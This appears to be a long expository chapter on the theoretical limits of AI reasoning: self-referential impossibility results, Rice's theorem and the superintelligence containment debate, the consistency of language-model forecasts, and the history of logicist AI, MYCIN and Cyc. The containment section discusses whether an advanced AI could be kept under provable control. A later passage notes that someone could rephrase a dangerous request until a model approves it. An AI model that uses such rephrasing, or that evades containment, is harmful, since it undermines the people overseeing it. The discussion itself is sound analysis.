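The full proof also covers systems that may run forever or make random choices. It uses traces, which are step-by-step records of a run of A. As Panigrahy and Sharan construct it, G now takes two inputs, a program P and a trace T, and does the following:

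1. Check whether T is a valid record of A examining P. If it isn't, stop.
2. If T ends with the answer "well-behaved" and P accepts the pair (P, T) as input, run P on that pair. Then output the word "Not" followed by whatever P output.
3. In every other case, stop.

Their first lemma is that G is well-behaved if A is accurate. Checking a trace takes finite time because the trace is finite. Only running P might take forever, and G runs P only when A has answered that P is well-behaved. If A is accurate, P then halts on every input, so G halts too.

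The second lemma is that A can never answer "well-behaved" about G. If it did, it would leave a trace T*, and G could then be given the pair (G, T*) as input. Because the trace is valid and ends with "well-behaved", G would run itself on the same pair and put "Not" in front of the output. If G halted, its output would have to equal that same output with an extra word in front, which is impossible. G would instead call itself endlessly, so A's answer would be wrong. The lemma therefore depends on A being accurate, since an inaccurate system could give the wrong answer. Random choices don't help A, because if it has any chance of answering "well-behaved", some valid trace ends that way.

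### Plans, graphs and probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning by treating the run of a program as a planning problem. Each state of the computer's memory is a state in the problem, each step of the program is a move, and the goal is any state in which the program has halted, so a plan exists exactly when the program halts. They then use a program that halts only if A answers that the program doesn't halt. An accurate A can't give that answer, so the program runs forever. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that no plan exists, but A has to output "don't know".

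Planning problems of this type can have infinitely many states. In a finite network of points and links, a program can always find out whether one point is reachable from another by following every link, so the result there concerns time. Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that stops if A answers that the program will not stop within T steps. If A gives that answer much before the limit, the program stops in time and the answer is wrong. A therefore has to run for almost T steps before it can answer. With T at 10^18 and a billion steps a second, that takes about 32 years. Someone who trusts A can still prove that the program will not stop within T steps, and the proof is equally short for every T.

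Their final extension relaxes the accuracy requirement. Suppose A answers "halts" with probability p when it examines a program. Panigrahy and Sharan count A as calibrated if, whenever p is above zero, the program's actual probability of halting is within 0.25 of p. (The same condition applies to the answer "does not halt".) They construct a program that runs A on its own code many times to estimate whether p is above one half. If it seems to be, the program loops forever, and otherwise it halts.

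If p is above 0.5, the program halts with probability at most 0.01. If p is between 0 and 0.5, it halts with probability at least 0.99. If p is exactly 0.5, the estimate usually never settles, and the program halts with probability at most 0.1. The gap is more than 0.25 in all these cases, so a calibrated A can never answer "halts", and the program then halts with probability at least 0.99. Replacing certainty with rough probabilities is therefore not enough to avoid the problem.

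### How much the theorem depends on its definitions

The hard instance contains the system that has to solve it. A developer could train a new version of A that answers correctly about G, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that the same construction then produces another program that defeats the new version. Each system has its own program that it can't answer correctly about, though a different system may be able to.

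A system that makes mistakes still has the blind spot. In the simple version, G loops if A answers "well-behaved" and stops if A answers "not well-behaved", so both answers are wrong. A heuristic system that always guesses would get G wrong, whereas an accurate one would output "don't know". The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect heuristic systems to do better on these instances.

The theorem excludes only the combination of all three properties, so it doesn't rule out a human-level system that gives up accuracy. But a system can meet the definition of human-level without being useful, because the definition requires only some chance of solving each instance. A program that flips a coin between "well-behaved" and "not well-behaved" has an even chance of being right about every program it examines, so it qualifies as a human-level reasoning system for this task, even though nobody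 would want to use it.

Humans fail a similar test. Suppose Anna is a mathematician who never asserts anything false, and her colleague Ben trusts her. Consider the sentence "Anna will never assert this sentence". If Anna asserted it, it would be false, so she never does. The sentence is therefore true, and Ben can say so, but Anna can't. If one such sentence is enough to show that a system falls short of human-level reasoning, Anna falls short of it too.

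The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds must exceed any machine because people can see the truth of statements that a formal system can't prove. Critics replied that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from this older argument and don't claim that people reason better than machines in general. In their theorem, the human's advantage comes from assuming that a different reasoner, A, is accurate.

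The human has to assume that A is accurate to conclude that G halts, because the rest of the argument shows only that G halts if A is accurate. A system that can state conditional claims could prove this one too, and G would not react, because G responds only to the answer "well-behaved". But A can't assume its own accuracy and then answer "well-behaved", because that answer would make the assumption false. (Löb's theorem is a related obstacle for systems that try to prove that their own future versions are trustworthy.) The human's assumption may also be false. If people trust A because it has been right about a million programs, their proof that G halts is only as reliable as that evidence.

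Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions of the three properties could be compatible and still useful. One such definition might call a system human-level if it solves as many problems from a large, varied collection as a skilled person does. Their theorem doesn't rule out an accurate and trusted system that meets this standard.

### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

No program can determine, for every program, whether that program halts. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same is true of every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. His theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it contains a particular instruction, and these are easy to check.

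A property such as "never does anything unsafe" concerns a program's behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies. Suppose an engineer has a checker that can tell whether any given program will ever carry out a certain unsafe action. To find out whether a harmless program halts, the engineer writes a new program that runs it and then carries out the unsafe action. The new program is unsafe exactly when the harmless one halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

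In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to argue that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, will be contained. After the argument attracted press attention, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). According to the reply, Alfonseca and colleagues reason that a superintelligence would be general enough to run any program, so ensuring that it is safe would require ensuring that arbitrary programs are safe, which is impossible.

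CSER answers that engineers need guarantees only for the programs they build. A program that prints one sentence and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved that far larger programs, including an operating system, meet their specifications. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but anyone can learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. A designer can choose a program that comes with a proof and reject the others. This excludes some safe programs, but a designer who needs only one good program can accept that.

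Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply, so they assume that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs in unpredictable ways. CSER responds that designers could build one that doesn't, and that solving the problems people care about doesn't require this. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out the steps of any program, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

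Even a system that runs arbitrary programs can have provable limits. If a timer stops every program after a trillion steps, all of them halt. If a separate controller keeps the delivery robot's motors to walking pace, no program on the robot's main computer can make it go faster. An engineer can prove such a limit without knowing what the programs do, as long as the programs can't bypass the timer or the controller. This works for speed because a controller can measure it, but nobody has a device that detects most of the harms people fear from a superintelligence, such as large-scale deception.

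CSER's reply therefore shows that safety proofs are possible in principle, but not that they are feasible for advanced AI. CSER warns that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences. The reply also works best for programs that people write with a proof in mind, whereas developers create today's most capable systems through training.

### Ordinary tasks

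None of these theorems shows how often an accurate system would have to decline a question that people actually ask. Delivery software doesn't normally contain a copy of the program that checks it and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that such self-reference may become plausible for general-purpose systems. For example, a company might ask an AI system to review code that calls the same system. That would cause this difficulty only if the code also acted against the review's verdict. If the reviewer answered "don't know" about such code, the company would have a good reason not to run it.

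On most everyday tasks, such as recognising closed doors in photographs, an accurate system would give no answer because nobody has stated the problem exactly enough for a proof. That obstacle would remain even if every mathematical truth were provable.

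## Do inconsistent beliefs make a system weaker?

A system that answers questions it can't settle by proof will sometimes be wrong, and some of its wrong answers will contradict its right ones. In classical logic, any statement follows from a single contradiction. Yet people and language models contradict themselves often and still get a lot done, so how much harm a contradiction does must depend on how a system uses its beliefs.

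### How a contradiction spreads

The delivery robot derived both that door 4 is locked and that it isn't. From these two beliefs it can reach any conclusion in three lines:

1. Door 4 is locked.
2. Door 4 is locked, or the lift is on fire.
3. The lift is on fire.

Line 1 is one of the robot's two beliefs. Line 2 follows because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is true. Line 3 follows from line 2 and the robot's other belief, that door 4 is not locked, which rules out the first part. Any sentence could replace the one about fire, including "the lift is not on fire", so the two beliefs imply every sentence, a result logicians call explosion. A robot that drew every consequence of these beliefs would end up believing every sentence and its denial, and could no longer use its beliefs to choose between actions.

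Paraconsistent logics prevent explosion by rejecting at least one of these steps, usually the one that leads to line 3. Heuristic systems avoid it more simply, by drawing only a few of the consequences of what they believe. Someone who has heard conflicting reports about a door has no reason to form the sentence on line 2. A language model produces text that its training has made likely, and text that goes from a locked door to a burning lift is rare.

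A system that draws few conclusions from its beliefs also misses useful ones. For example, a robot that never combines "the stairs are blocked" with "the lift is out of order" will set off for the third floor without realizing that it can't get there.

### Minsky's objection to consistency

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, thought AI researchers cared far too much about consistency. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), he wrote that a machine whose intelligence is still developing doesn't need to be consistent and probably shouldn't aim to be. He argued that nobody is ever completely consistent, and that what matters is how a thinker handles conflicts and learns from mistakes.

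One of Minsky's examples is nearness. It seems reasonable that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. But in a corridor of twenty doors, each near the next, applying this rule repeatedly gives the conclusion that door 1 is near door 20, and eventually that everything is near everything else. Minsky complained that a logical system has no natural way to express "use this rule at most three times, unless there is a good reason". A person who accepts the rule and also knows that door 1 is far from door 20 has inconsistent beliefs, but never reaches the contradiction because they apply the rule only once or twice.

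A robot can represent doors consistently by storing their positions in metres and calculating distances. Minsky's example is more persuasive for ideas that nobody knows how to measure, such as the similarity of two legal cases.

Minsky also took Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that enforcing consistency limits a system. He was partly right, because the theorem, as Barkley Rosser later strengthened it, implies that a program which accepts the usual axioms of arithmetic must either leave some questions about arithmetic open or contradict itself. But contradictions don't make a program's answers any better.

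Minsky returned to the subject in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (1980), a paper about humour. He argued that common-sense reasoning is unreliable and can't be repaired, so people have to learn where it fails. For example, most people accept that if most A's are B's and most B's are C's, then most A's are C's. The rule is false, because penguins are birds and most birds fly, but penguins don't. It is still useful, especially to children, who meet few exceptions.

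In Minsky's account, people look for "islands" of consistency where ordinary reasoning is safe, and learn "censors" that mark where it becomes dangerous. Cyc, a large collection of hand-written common-sense facts, was similarly divided into separate contexts. A censor detects the thoughts that led to an earlier mistake and diverts the thinker before the mistake recurs. Minsky repeated a story about a mathematician whose colleagues warned him that one more step in his proof would lead to a paradox, and who replied that he would not take that step. He also suggested that jokes help to build censors, which would explain why a joke is less funny the second time.

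Minsky offered no experiments to support this theory. A censor that forms after a mistake also gives no protection against a new kind of mistake. And by his own account, people work hard to avoid contradictions. He guessed that someone might need millions of censors to avoid ordinary nonsense. On this account, contradictions are a hazard that an intelligent system has to manage, which is a weaker claim than saying they make it intelligent.

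### The zookeeper's birds

Perlis argued in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* (1986) that a sensible reasoner can't avoid inconsistency. He counted something as a belief if an agent is willing to use it as a step in planning. Someone who walks to where they parked their car, without making other arrangements, believes the car is still there. If they also check the bus timetable in case the car is gone, they believe only that it is probably there.

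Much everyday planning relies on defaults like the robot's rule about corridor A. For example, a reasoner that is told "Tweety is a bird" concludes that Tweety can fly. Perlis called the move from "probably flies" to "flies" a jump. If the reasoner then learns that Tweety is an ostrich, it has to withdraw the conclusion, and Perlis called this withdrawal a fix.

Suppose a zookeeper has recorded 1,000 birds as healthy and able to fly. He remembers and still accepts all 1,000 conclusions. He also knows that such judgements are sometimes wrong, so he believes that at least one of these birds can't fly. His beliefs are inconsistent because they can't all be true. Perlis proved more generally that no reasoner can be consistent if it remembers its default conclusions and believes that at least one of those it still holds is false.

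The zookeeper acts on both sides of the contradiction. He believes of each bird that it can fly away, so he keeps every cage shut and doesn't point out any particular bird to the vet. But he also believes that some of the birds are ill, so he worries when the vet is late. He avoids explosion by never joining his 1,000 conclusions into the single claim that all the birds can fly. A program that draws every classical consequence of its beliefs has to take that step.

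Perlis saw temporary inconsistency as one of the main things that drive common-sense reasoning, because the reasoner notices the conflict and removes it. He did not think that people tolerate every contradiction. A person who plans to drop a cup by letting go can't also assume, in the same plan, that honey will hold it to their fingers. When someone points out the honey, the conflict shows that the plan needs to change.

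The zookeeper can avoid the contradiction by using probabilities. Suppose he gives each bird a 0.99 chance of being able to fly and treats the birds as independent. The chance that all 1,000 can fly is then 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so he can be almost certain that at least one can't. These beliefs are coherent. The contradiction appeared because he rounded 0.99 up to "true". But rounding saves work, since a plan that treats each bird as able to fly is much simpler than one that keeps track of 1,000 probabilities.

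### Betting against incoherent forecasts

A Dutch book can expose incoherence in the probabilities a system states. It is a set of bets, at the system's own odds, that loses the system money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against a finite set of forecasts exactly when they are incoherent.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used this theorem to test language models. In one example, a model forecast a share's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The last range consists of the other two, so its probability should have been the sum of theirs, 0.7833.

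Suppose a trader makes three bets at these odds, each paying £100 if the event happens, so that a bet on an event with probability 0.4000 costs £40. The trader buys bets on the two smaller ranges for a total of £78.33 and sells a bet on the whole range for £81.67.

| Return | Bet on −1 to 0 | Bet on 0 to 1 | Bet against −1 to 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | +£60.00 | −£38.33 | −£18.33 | +£3.34 |
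| Between 0 and 1 | −£40.00 | +£61.67 | −£18.33 | +£3.34 |
| Anything else | −£40.00 | −£38.33 | +£81.67 | +£3.34 |

The trader gains £3.34 in every case. Since the stakes add up to £300, this is a sure profit of about £0.011 per pound staked. Andrews and Sarkar use the largest such profit as their measure of incoherence. This measure also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent. Here, that means raising the first two probabilities by about 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount.

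A forecaster with incoherent probabilities can refuse to bet, but the incoherence also makes the forecasts less accurate. The Brier score measures the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues implies that replacing incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent ones improves the total score whatever happens. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends this theorem.

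In the share example, the improvement is tiny. If the return falls between −1 and 0, the repair lowers the sum of the three squared errors from 0.5405 to 0.5401. The guaranteed improvement grows with the square of the adjustment, so a slightly incoherent forecaster loses almost nothing, while one that is ten times as incoherent loses about a hundred times as much.

Coherence alone doesn't make forecasts accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

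### A chess program that disagreed with itself

The chess program Leela Chess Zero is an early example of a very strong system with inconsistent judgements. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested this open-source program, which played far better than any human, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Leela uses a neural network and a search through possible moves to score a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They compared its scores for positions that must have the same value under the rules of chess. For example, if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating the board does not change the position's value.

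Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns and compared each with rotated or mirrored versions. In 20.2% of cases the scores differed by more than 0.05. These positions rarely occur in master games, and each had seven transformed versions, any of which could produce the difference. They also took 400,000 positions from a database of real games and swapped the roles of White and Black. Only 0.4% of those scores differed by more than 0.05, and fewer than 0.01% by more than 0.5.

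Some of the errors could have lost a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%.

More search reduced the failures, but slowly. With eight times as much search, their number fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, reducing them a hundredfold would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

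Leela could play so well despite these failures partly because a player only has to choose a good move. A small error in a score often doesn't change which move ranks highest, and a human opponent doesn't know which positions Leela misjudges. But when Fluri and colleagues used a program to search for positions that made Leela inconsistent, they found up to nine times as many failures as with random positions. They also cite researchers who beat superhuman Go programs with simple strategies designed against them.

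### Language models as forecasters

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen language models on 100 stock-days, each being one share on one date between August and December 2025. The models saw the share's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. The researchers divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them, such as a return in either of the two middle ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, so a model couldn't see its other answers, and then calculated the largest sure profit.

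GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent, with an average sure profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, nearly a hundred times as much. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models were generally more accurate. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

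This doesn't show that coherence caused the accuracy. A model that calculates more carefully could do better on both. Several of the models were also trained on data from after the test dates, so they may have known some of the outcomes. The most coherent model was not the most capable in general, since the test included much newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The theorem about Brier scores allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy the worst model, Mistral, lost through incoherence. Making its forecasts coherent would have improved its average score by at least 0.003, while the gap between the best and worst of the fifteen scores was 0.019. For GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed improvement is close to zero.

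In further experiments, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so chance variation explains little of its incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and most of them increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. Questions that linked two shares or several days also increased it. But when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one session, the incoherence almost disappeared. This suggests that the model works from one set of assumptions within a session but from different ones across sessions.

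In an earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tried to improve forecasters by making them more consistent. They checked models against ten rules of probability, including the rule that the probabilities of an event and its denial must add up to 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke this rule substantially in more than half of the tests. Giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its denial counted as a substantial violation. Across models, the correlation between overall consistency and accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure.

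Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers to make them consistent with each other. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a better total over a fixed set of related forecasts but allows any single forecast in the set to get worse. In the share example, raising the probability of a return between −1 and 0 makes that forecast worse if the return turns out to be 0.5. The adjusted forecaster reported only one answer from each set, so the guarantee didn't apply to it. A forecaster can also satisfy some rules without any information about the questions, since one that gives 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks.

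Inconsistent models can still be useful forecasters. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,367 real events that people had bet on in prediction markets, all resolved by October 2025. Many models were well calibrated, meaning that events to which they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. The researchers calculated that some models' forecasts would also have earned promising returns on the markets. But the models were slower than the markets to take in new information as an event approached. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) describe groups of models as rivalling groups of human forecasters.

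### Beliefs that improve without ever being consistent

No program can have fully coherent beliefs about arithmetic, which would give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence that the axioms refute. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) proposed logical induction, a standard that a program can meet.

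The program sets prices between 0 and 1 for sentences of mathematics and revises them every day as a theorem prover publishes more proofs. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, so the price acts as a probability. Traders buy and sell shares at the program's prices. Each trader is an efficient program, meaning that it chooses its trades on day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The program is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it.

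Suppose the program one day prices "the millionth digit of pi is 7" at 0.3 and its denial at 0.6. A trader can buy one share of each for 0.9 and eventually collect 1. The standard allows this gain of 0.1, but it doesn't allow the program to keep making such mistakes forever where an efficient trader can find them, because the gains would then add up without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, their program adds a few more traders from a list of all efficient traders and limits how much each can lose. It then combines their trades and searches for prices at which the combined trades gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

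The program's beliefs are incoherent on every day, because it has considered only finitely many sentences and assigns probability zero to the rest and to their denials. But over time its probabilities approach a single coherent distribution. They can also become reasonable before any proof is available. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of pi, the probability the program assigns to "this digit is 7" approaches 0.1 for digits that nobody has had time to calculate.

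The construction is far too slow to use, and its long-run guarantee puts no useful limit on how bad the prices are after a thousand days. But it shows that we can prove something valuable about a reasoner even if its beliefs are never consistent. Dragonevskiy applies a similar idea to language models, using traders who can bet on only two or three related claims at once. A computer can check for such bets quickly, whereas checking all of a system's probabilities together is NP-complete.

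### A source of strength or a bearable cost?

The available evidence mostly links greater consistency with better performance, the opposite of what we would expect if inconsistency were a source of strength. Leela became more consistent as it searched more, and the more coherent language models made better forecasts.

Dragonevskiy tested the question more directly by training small language models, with up to 7 billion weights, against a program that searched for sure profits. In the first version, incoherence between claims and their denials fell about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs produced models that gave uninformative answers. After he added a reward for good calibration, the models became more coherent without losing accuracy on their task. They still stated falsehoods, and the largest model often achieved coherence by being almost certain of everything. The study is a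 single-author preprint about small models, so it doesn't show what would happen with leading ones.

The case for inconsistency is stronger when it concerns how systems acquire their abilities. Language models learn from authors who disagree. Dragonevskiy considers two authors with recognisable styles, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. Suppose each author wrote 80% of the passages in their own style, and the other wrote the rest. The model that predicts the text best will give the claim a probability of 0.8 when asked in the asserting author's style and 0.2 when asked in the denying author's style. More data or a larger model doesn't change this, because both answers correctly predict the text. A developer who insisted on consistent training data would have to settle every such disagreement or discard much of the text.

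Tolerating inconsistency helps a system more than inconsistency itself does. A system that can act before it has reconciled its beliefs can learn from conflicting sources and doesn't have to spend time checking everything it believes. The resulting contradictions are a drawback, but for most purposes a small one, provided the system doesn't draw every conclusion that follows from them.

Inconsistency does more harm when a single answer decides something important. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to decide whether suspects should get bail. In some cases it recommended bail only after the researchers had added another crime to the suspect's record. At least one of those two decisions must be wrong, whatever one's view of who should get bail. The model's good average performance doesn't help a suspect who receives the wrong decision.

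Inconsistency also does more harm when someone can choose the questions. A person who wants approval for a dangerous request could rephrase it until a model's answers changed, much as a trader looks for prices that don't fit together. But the people responsible for a system can search for the same conflicts before deploying it. They don't need to know the right answers, so consistency checks are especially useful when people can't judge a system's answers. A failed check proves that something is wrong, but passing shows only that the tested answers fit together.

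## Which approach reached general capability first?

For decades, AI researchers disagreed about which kind of machine would first reach general capability, meaning competence across many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. Logicists wanted machines to reason by deduction from written facts, and they expected to reach general capability by writing down enough of what people know. Their critics expected logic to fail outside small, tidy problems, and some of them thought machines would have to learn instead. Both sides published their predictions, so the history is a rough test of who was right.

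### The case for writing knowledge down

The logicist programme dates from 1959, when McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* proposed the advice taker, a program that people would improve by telling it facts instead of rewriting its code. McCarthy counted a program as having common sense if it could deduce for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people told it and what it already knew. In his airport example, the program starts from sentences such as "I am at my desk", "my desk is at home" and "my car is at home", along with general rules about where a person can walk and where a car can go. From these it deduces that it can reach the airport by walking to the car and driving.

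Logicists expected that storing knowledge as written facts would lead to general capability, because a written fact isn't tied to one task. A program can use "My car is at home" to plan a trip, explain why the garage is full, or answer a neighbour who wants to borrow the car. The habit of pushing door handles, by contrast, is useful for little besides getting through doors.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked the paper at the conference where McCarthy presented it. He asked how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the few it needed as premises, a question McCarthy had left for later. He also pointed out that it might be cheaper to call a taxi, so "walk to the car" could hardly follow from the premises by sound deduction. Logicists spent much of the next thirty years on the two problems of finding the relevant facts and allowing for exceptions.

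In 1978 Patrick Hayes called for an all-out effort to write commonsense knowledge of the physical world in first-order logic, the version of classical logic that can express "all" and "some". McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, recalled that the idea was appealing because researchers could study a large body of knowledge without first writing a program that used it. Hayes worked on liquids, trying to state what everyone knows about pouring, spilling and filling.

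### The frame problem

Even a very small world turned out to be awkward to describe in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. If someone paints object A blue and then moves it to the garden, anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden. A logic program can derive only that A is in the garden, because the rules allow for the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

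The obvious repair is to add frame axioms, which are sentences about what an action leaves unchanged. This example needs two:

1. If an object had a certain colour before a move, it has that colour afterwards.
2. If an object was in a certain position before someone painted it, it is in that position afterwards.

A frame axiom states that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so the number of frame axioms approaches the number of actions multiplied by the number of properties. A household robot with 50 actions and 200 properties to track would need nearly 10,000 of them. McCarthy, in *The Frame Problem Today* (1986), described the frame problem as how to avoid stating everything an action doesn't change. He noted that writing the axioms out is possible when there are only a few actions and properties.

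Nonmonotonic logic seemed to offer a shorter answer, a single default rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Hanks and McDermott (1986) tested this in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* with a story in which someone loads a gun, waits a moment, and fires it at a man called Fred. People conclude that Fred dies. But the default rule also allows a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Each story contains one exception to the rule, since Fred stops being alive in the first and the gun stops being loaded in the second. Nothing in the logic favored either story, so the most it could prove was that one of them happened. Hanks and McDermott found the same weakness in every nonmonotonic logic they examined.

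Logicians soon found ways to give earlier events priority, so that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. By the 1990s they had several workable solutions to the technical frame problem, but they had needed nearly two decades of research to handle inferences that a small child makes easily.

### McDermott's change of mind

Drew McDermott had been a logicist and had worked with Jon Doyle on one of the early nonmonotonic logics, but in *A critique of pure reason* he announced that he no longer believed in the logicist programme. He argued that it depended on the assumption that a large part of thinking is deduction, and that this assumption was false. He thought that the meagre results so far were no accident and that further effort would not improve them much.

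One of his examples was an empty soda cup. Someone who sees it infers that somebody drank the soda, but this doesn't follow, because somebody might have poured it down the sink. The person has picked the best explanation, which deduction can't do. Doyle (1987) largely agreed with him in a published commentary, *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*.

In his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), written after an early version of McDermott's paper had circulated, McCarthy accepted that inferring a cause from an empty cup takes more than deduction, but he insisted that deduction is an essential part of it. His example was measuring a building by dropping a barometer from the roof and timing its fall. The formula for falling objects gives the height by exact calculation, but choosing that formula and deciding when to start and stop the watch take common sense. McCarthy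 also reported that his group had already produced two formalisms that dealt with Fred's death.

He then said that logicists would carry on, and that "the only real way to beat us is to think of a different way" that worked a lot better and wasn't logic in disguise. He bet that anyone who designed a new formalism for expressing commonsense knowledge in a form people could communicate would end up reintroducing most of logic.

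### MYCIN

While logicists argued over example problems about blocks and guns, some programs with looser standards were already doing expert work. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It used several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists, nearly all of them rules of thumb.

In a study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues collected prescriptions for ten cases of meningitis from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease and several less experienced prescribers. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. They found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65% of ratings, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for the Stanford specialists. Each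 prescriber received eighty ratings and MYCIN led the best specialist by only two, so the result shows that it was about as good as the specialists, not that it was better.

MYCIN combined evidence in a way that broke the rules of probability. Each of its rules had a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which measured how far the evidence supported a conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the program combined them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. It used the same formula even when both rules relied on much the same evidence, whereas in probability theory the answer depends on how the pieces of evidence are related.

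Certainty factors could also rank conclusions in the wrong order. MYCIN's designers defined a positive factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a laboratory result raises the probability of one disease from 0.80 to 0.90, it removes half of the doubt, so the factor is 0.5. If the same result raises the probability of another disease from 0.20 to 0.80, the factor is 0.75. The second disease gets the higher score although it is still less likely. J. Barclay Adams pointed out this fault in 1976 and showed that the combining rule agreed with probability theory only under strong assumptions of independence.

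MYCIN's advice was good anyway, probably in part because one antibiotic often covers several of the organisms that might be responsible. But although MYCIN had given up proof and coherence, it was still a narrow program that could only choose antibiotics. McCarthy pointed out that it had no concept of a patient who might die. If told that someone had cholera, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, although a patient whose dehydration went untreated would probably die long before the course ended.

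### Cyc

Douglas Lenat drew the opposite lesson from the narrowness of expert systems. In the 1970s and early 1980s he had written two programs, AM and EURISKO, that used rules of thumb to search for new ideas. AM rediscovered prime numbers. EURISKO helped Lenat win a national war-game tournament in 1981 by finding strange fleets that the rules allowed. Both programs made a burst of discoveries and then stopped finding new ones. Lenat concluded that people keep making discoveries because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of ordinary knowledge, and that somebody would have to write this knowledge down for a machine.

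Lenat began the CYC project in 1984. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that existing software was limited because it was brittle when it met problems its builders had not foreseen, and because adding knowledge to it took so much labour. According to Copeland's *CYC*, the project started with a budget of $50 million and was the most severe test yet of the idea that a machine can think by manipulating written symbols.

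Lenat predicted that about a million handwritten axioms would give Cyc enough background to understand ordinary text, and that from the mid-1990s it would learn mostly by reading. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that the million axioms were in place. They included the facts that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. He wrote that he had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years.

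Liu's *Cyc* reports that the project eventually accumulated 30 million rules, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years. That is 15,000 rules per person-year, or about 60 per person every working day for forty years. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how staff found these rules by reading random sentences and asking what the writer had assumed the reader knew. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" must refer to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would write this in logic, generalise it to "animals have heads", and add that a horse has only one head and keeps it for life.

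### How Cyc drew its conclusions

Lenat and Marcus use a short example to explain Cyc's reasoning. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The system has these axioms, among others:

1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. When someone you love accomplishes something significant, and you find out, it makes you happy.
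5. When something makes you happy, you smile.

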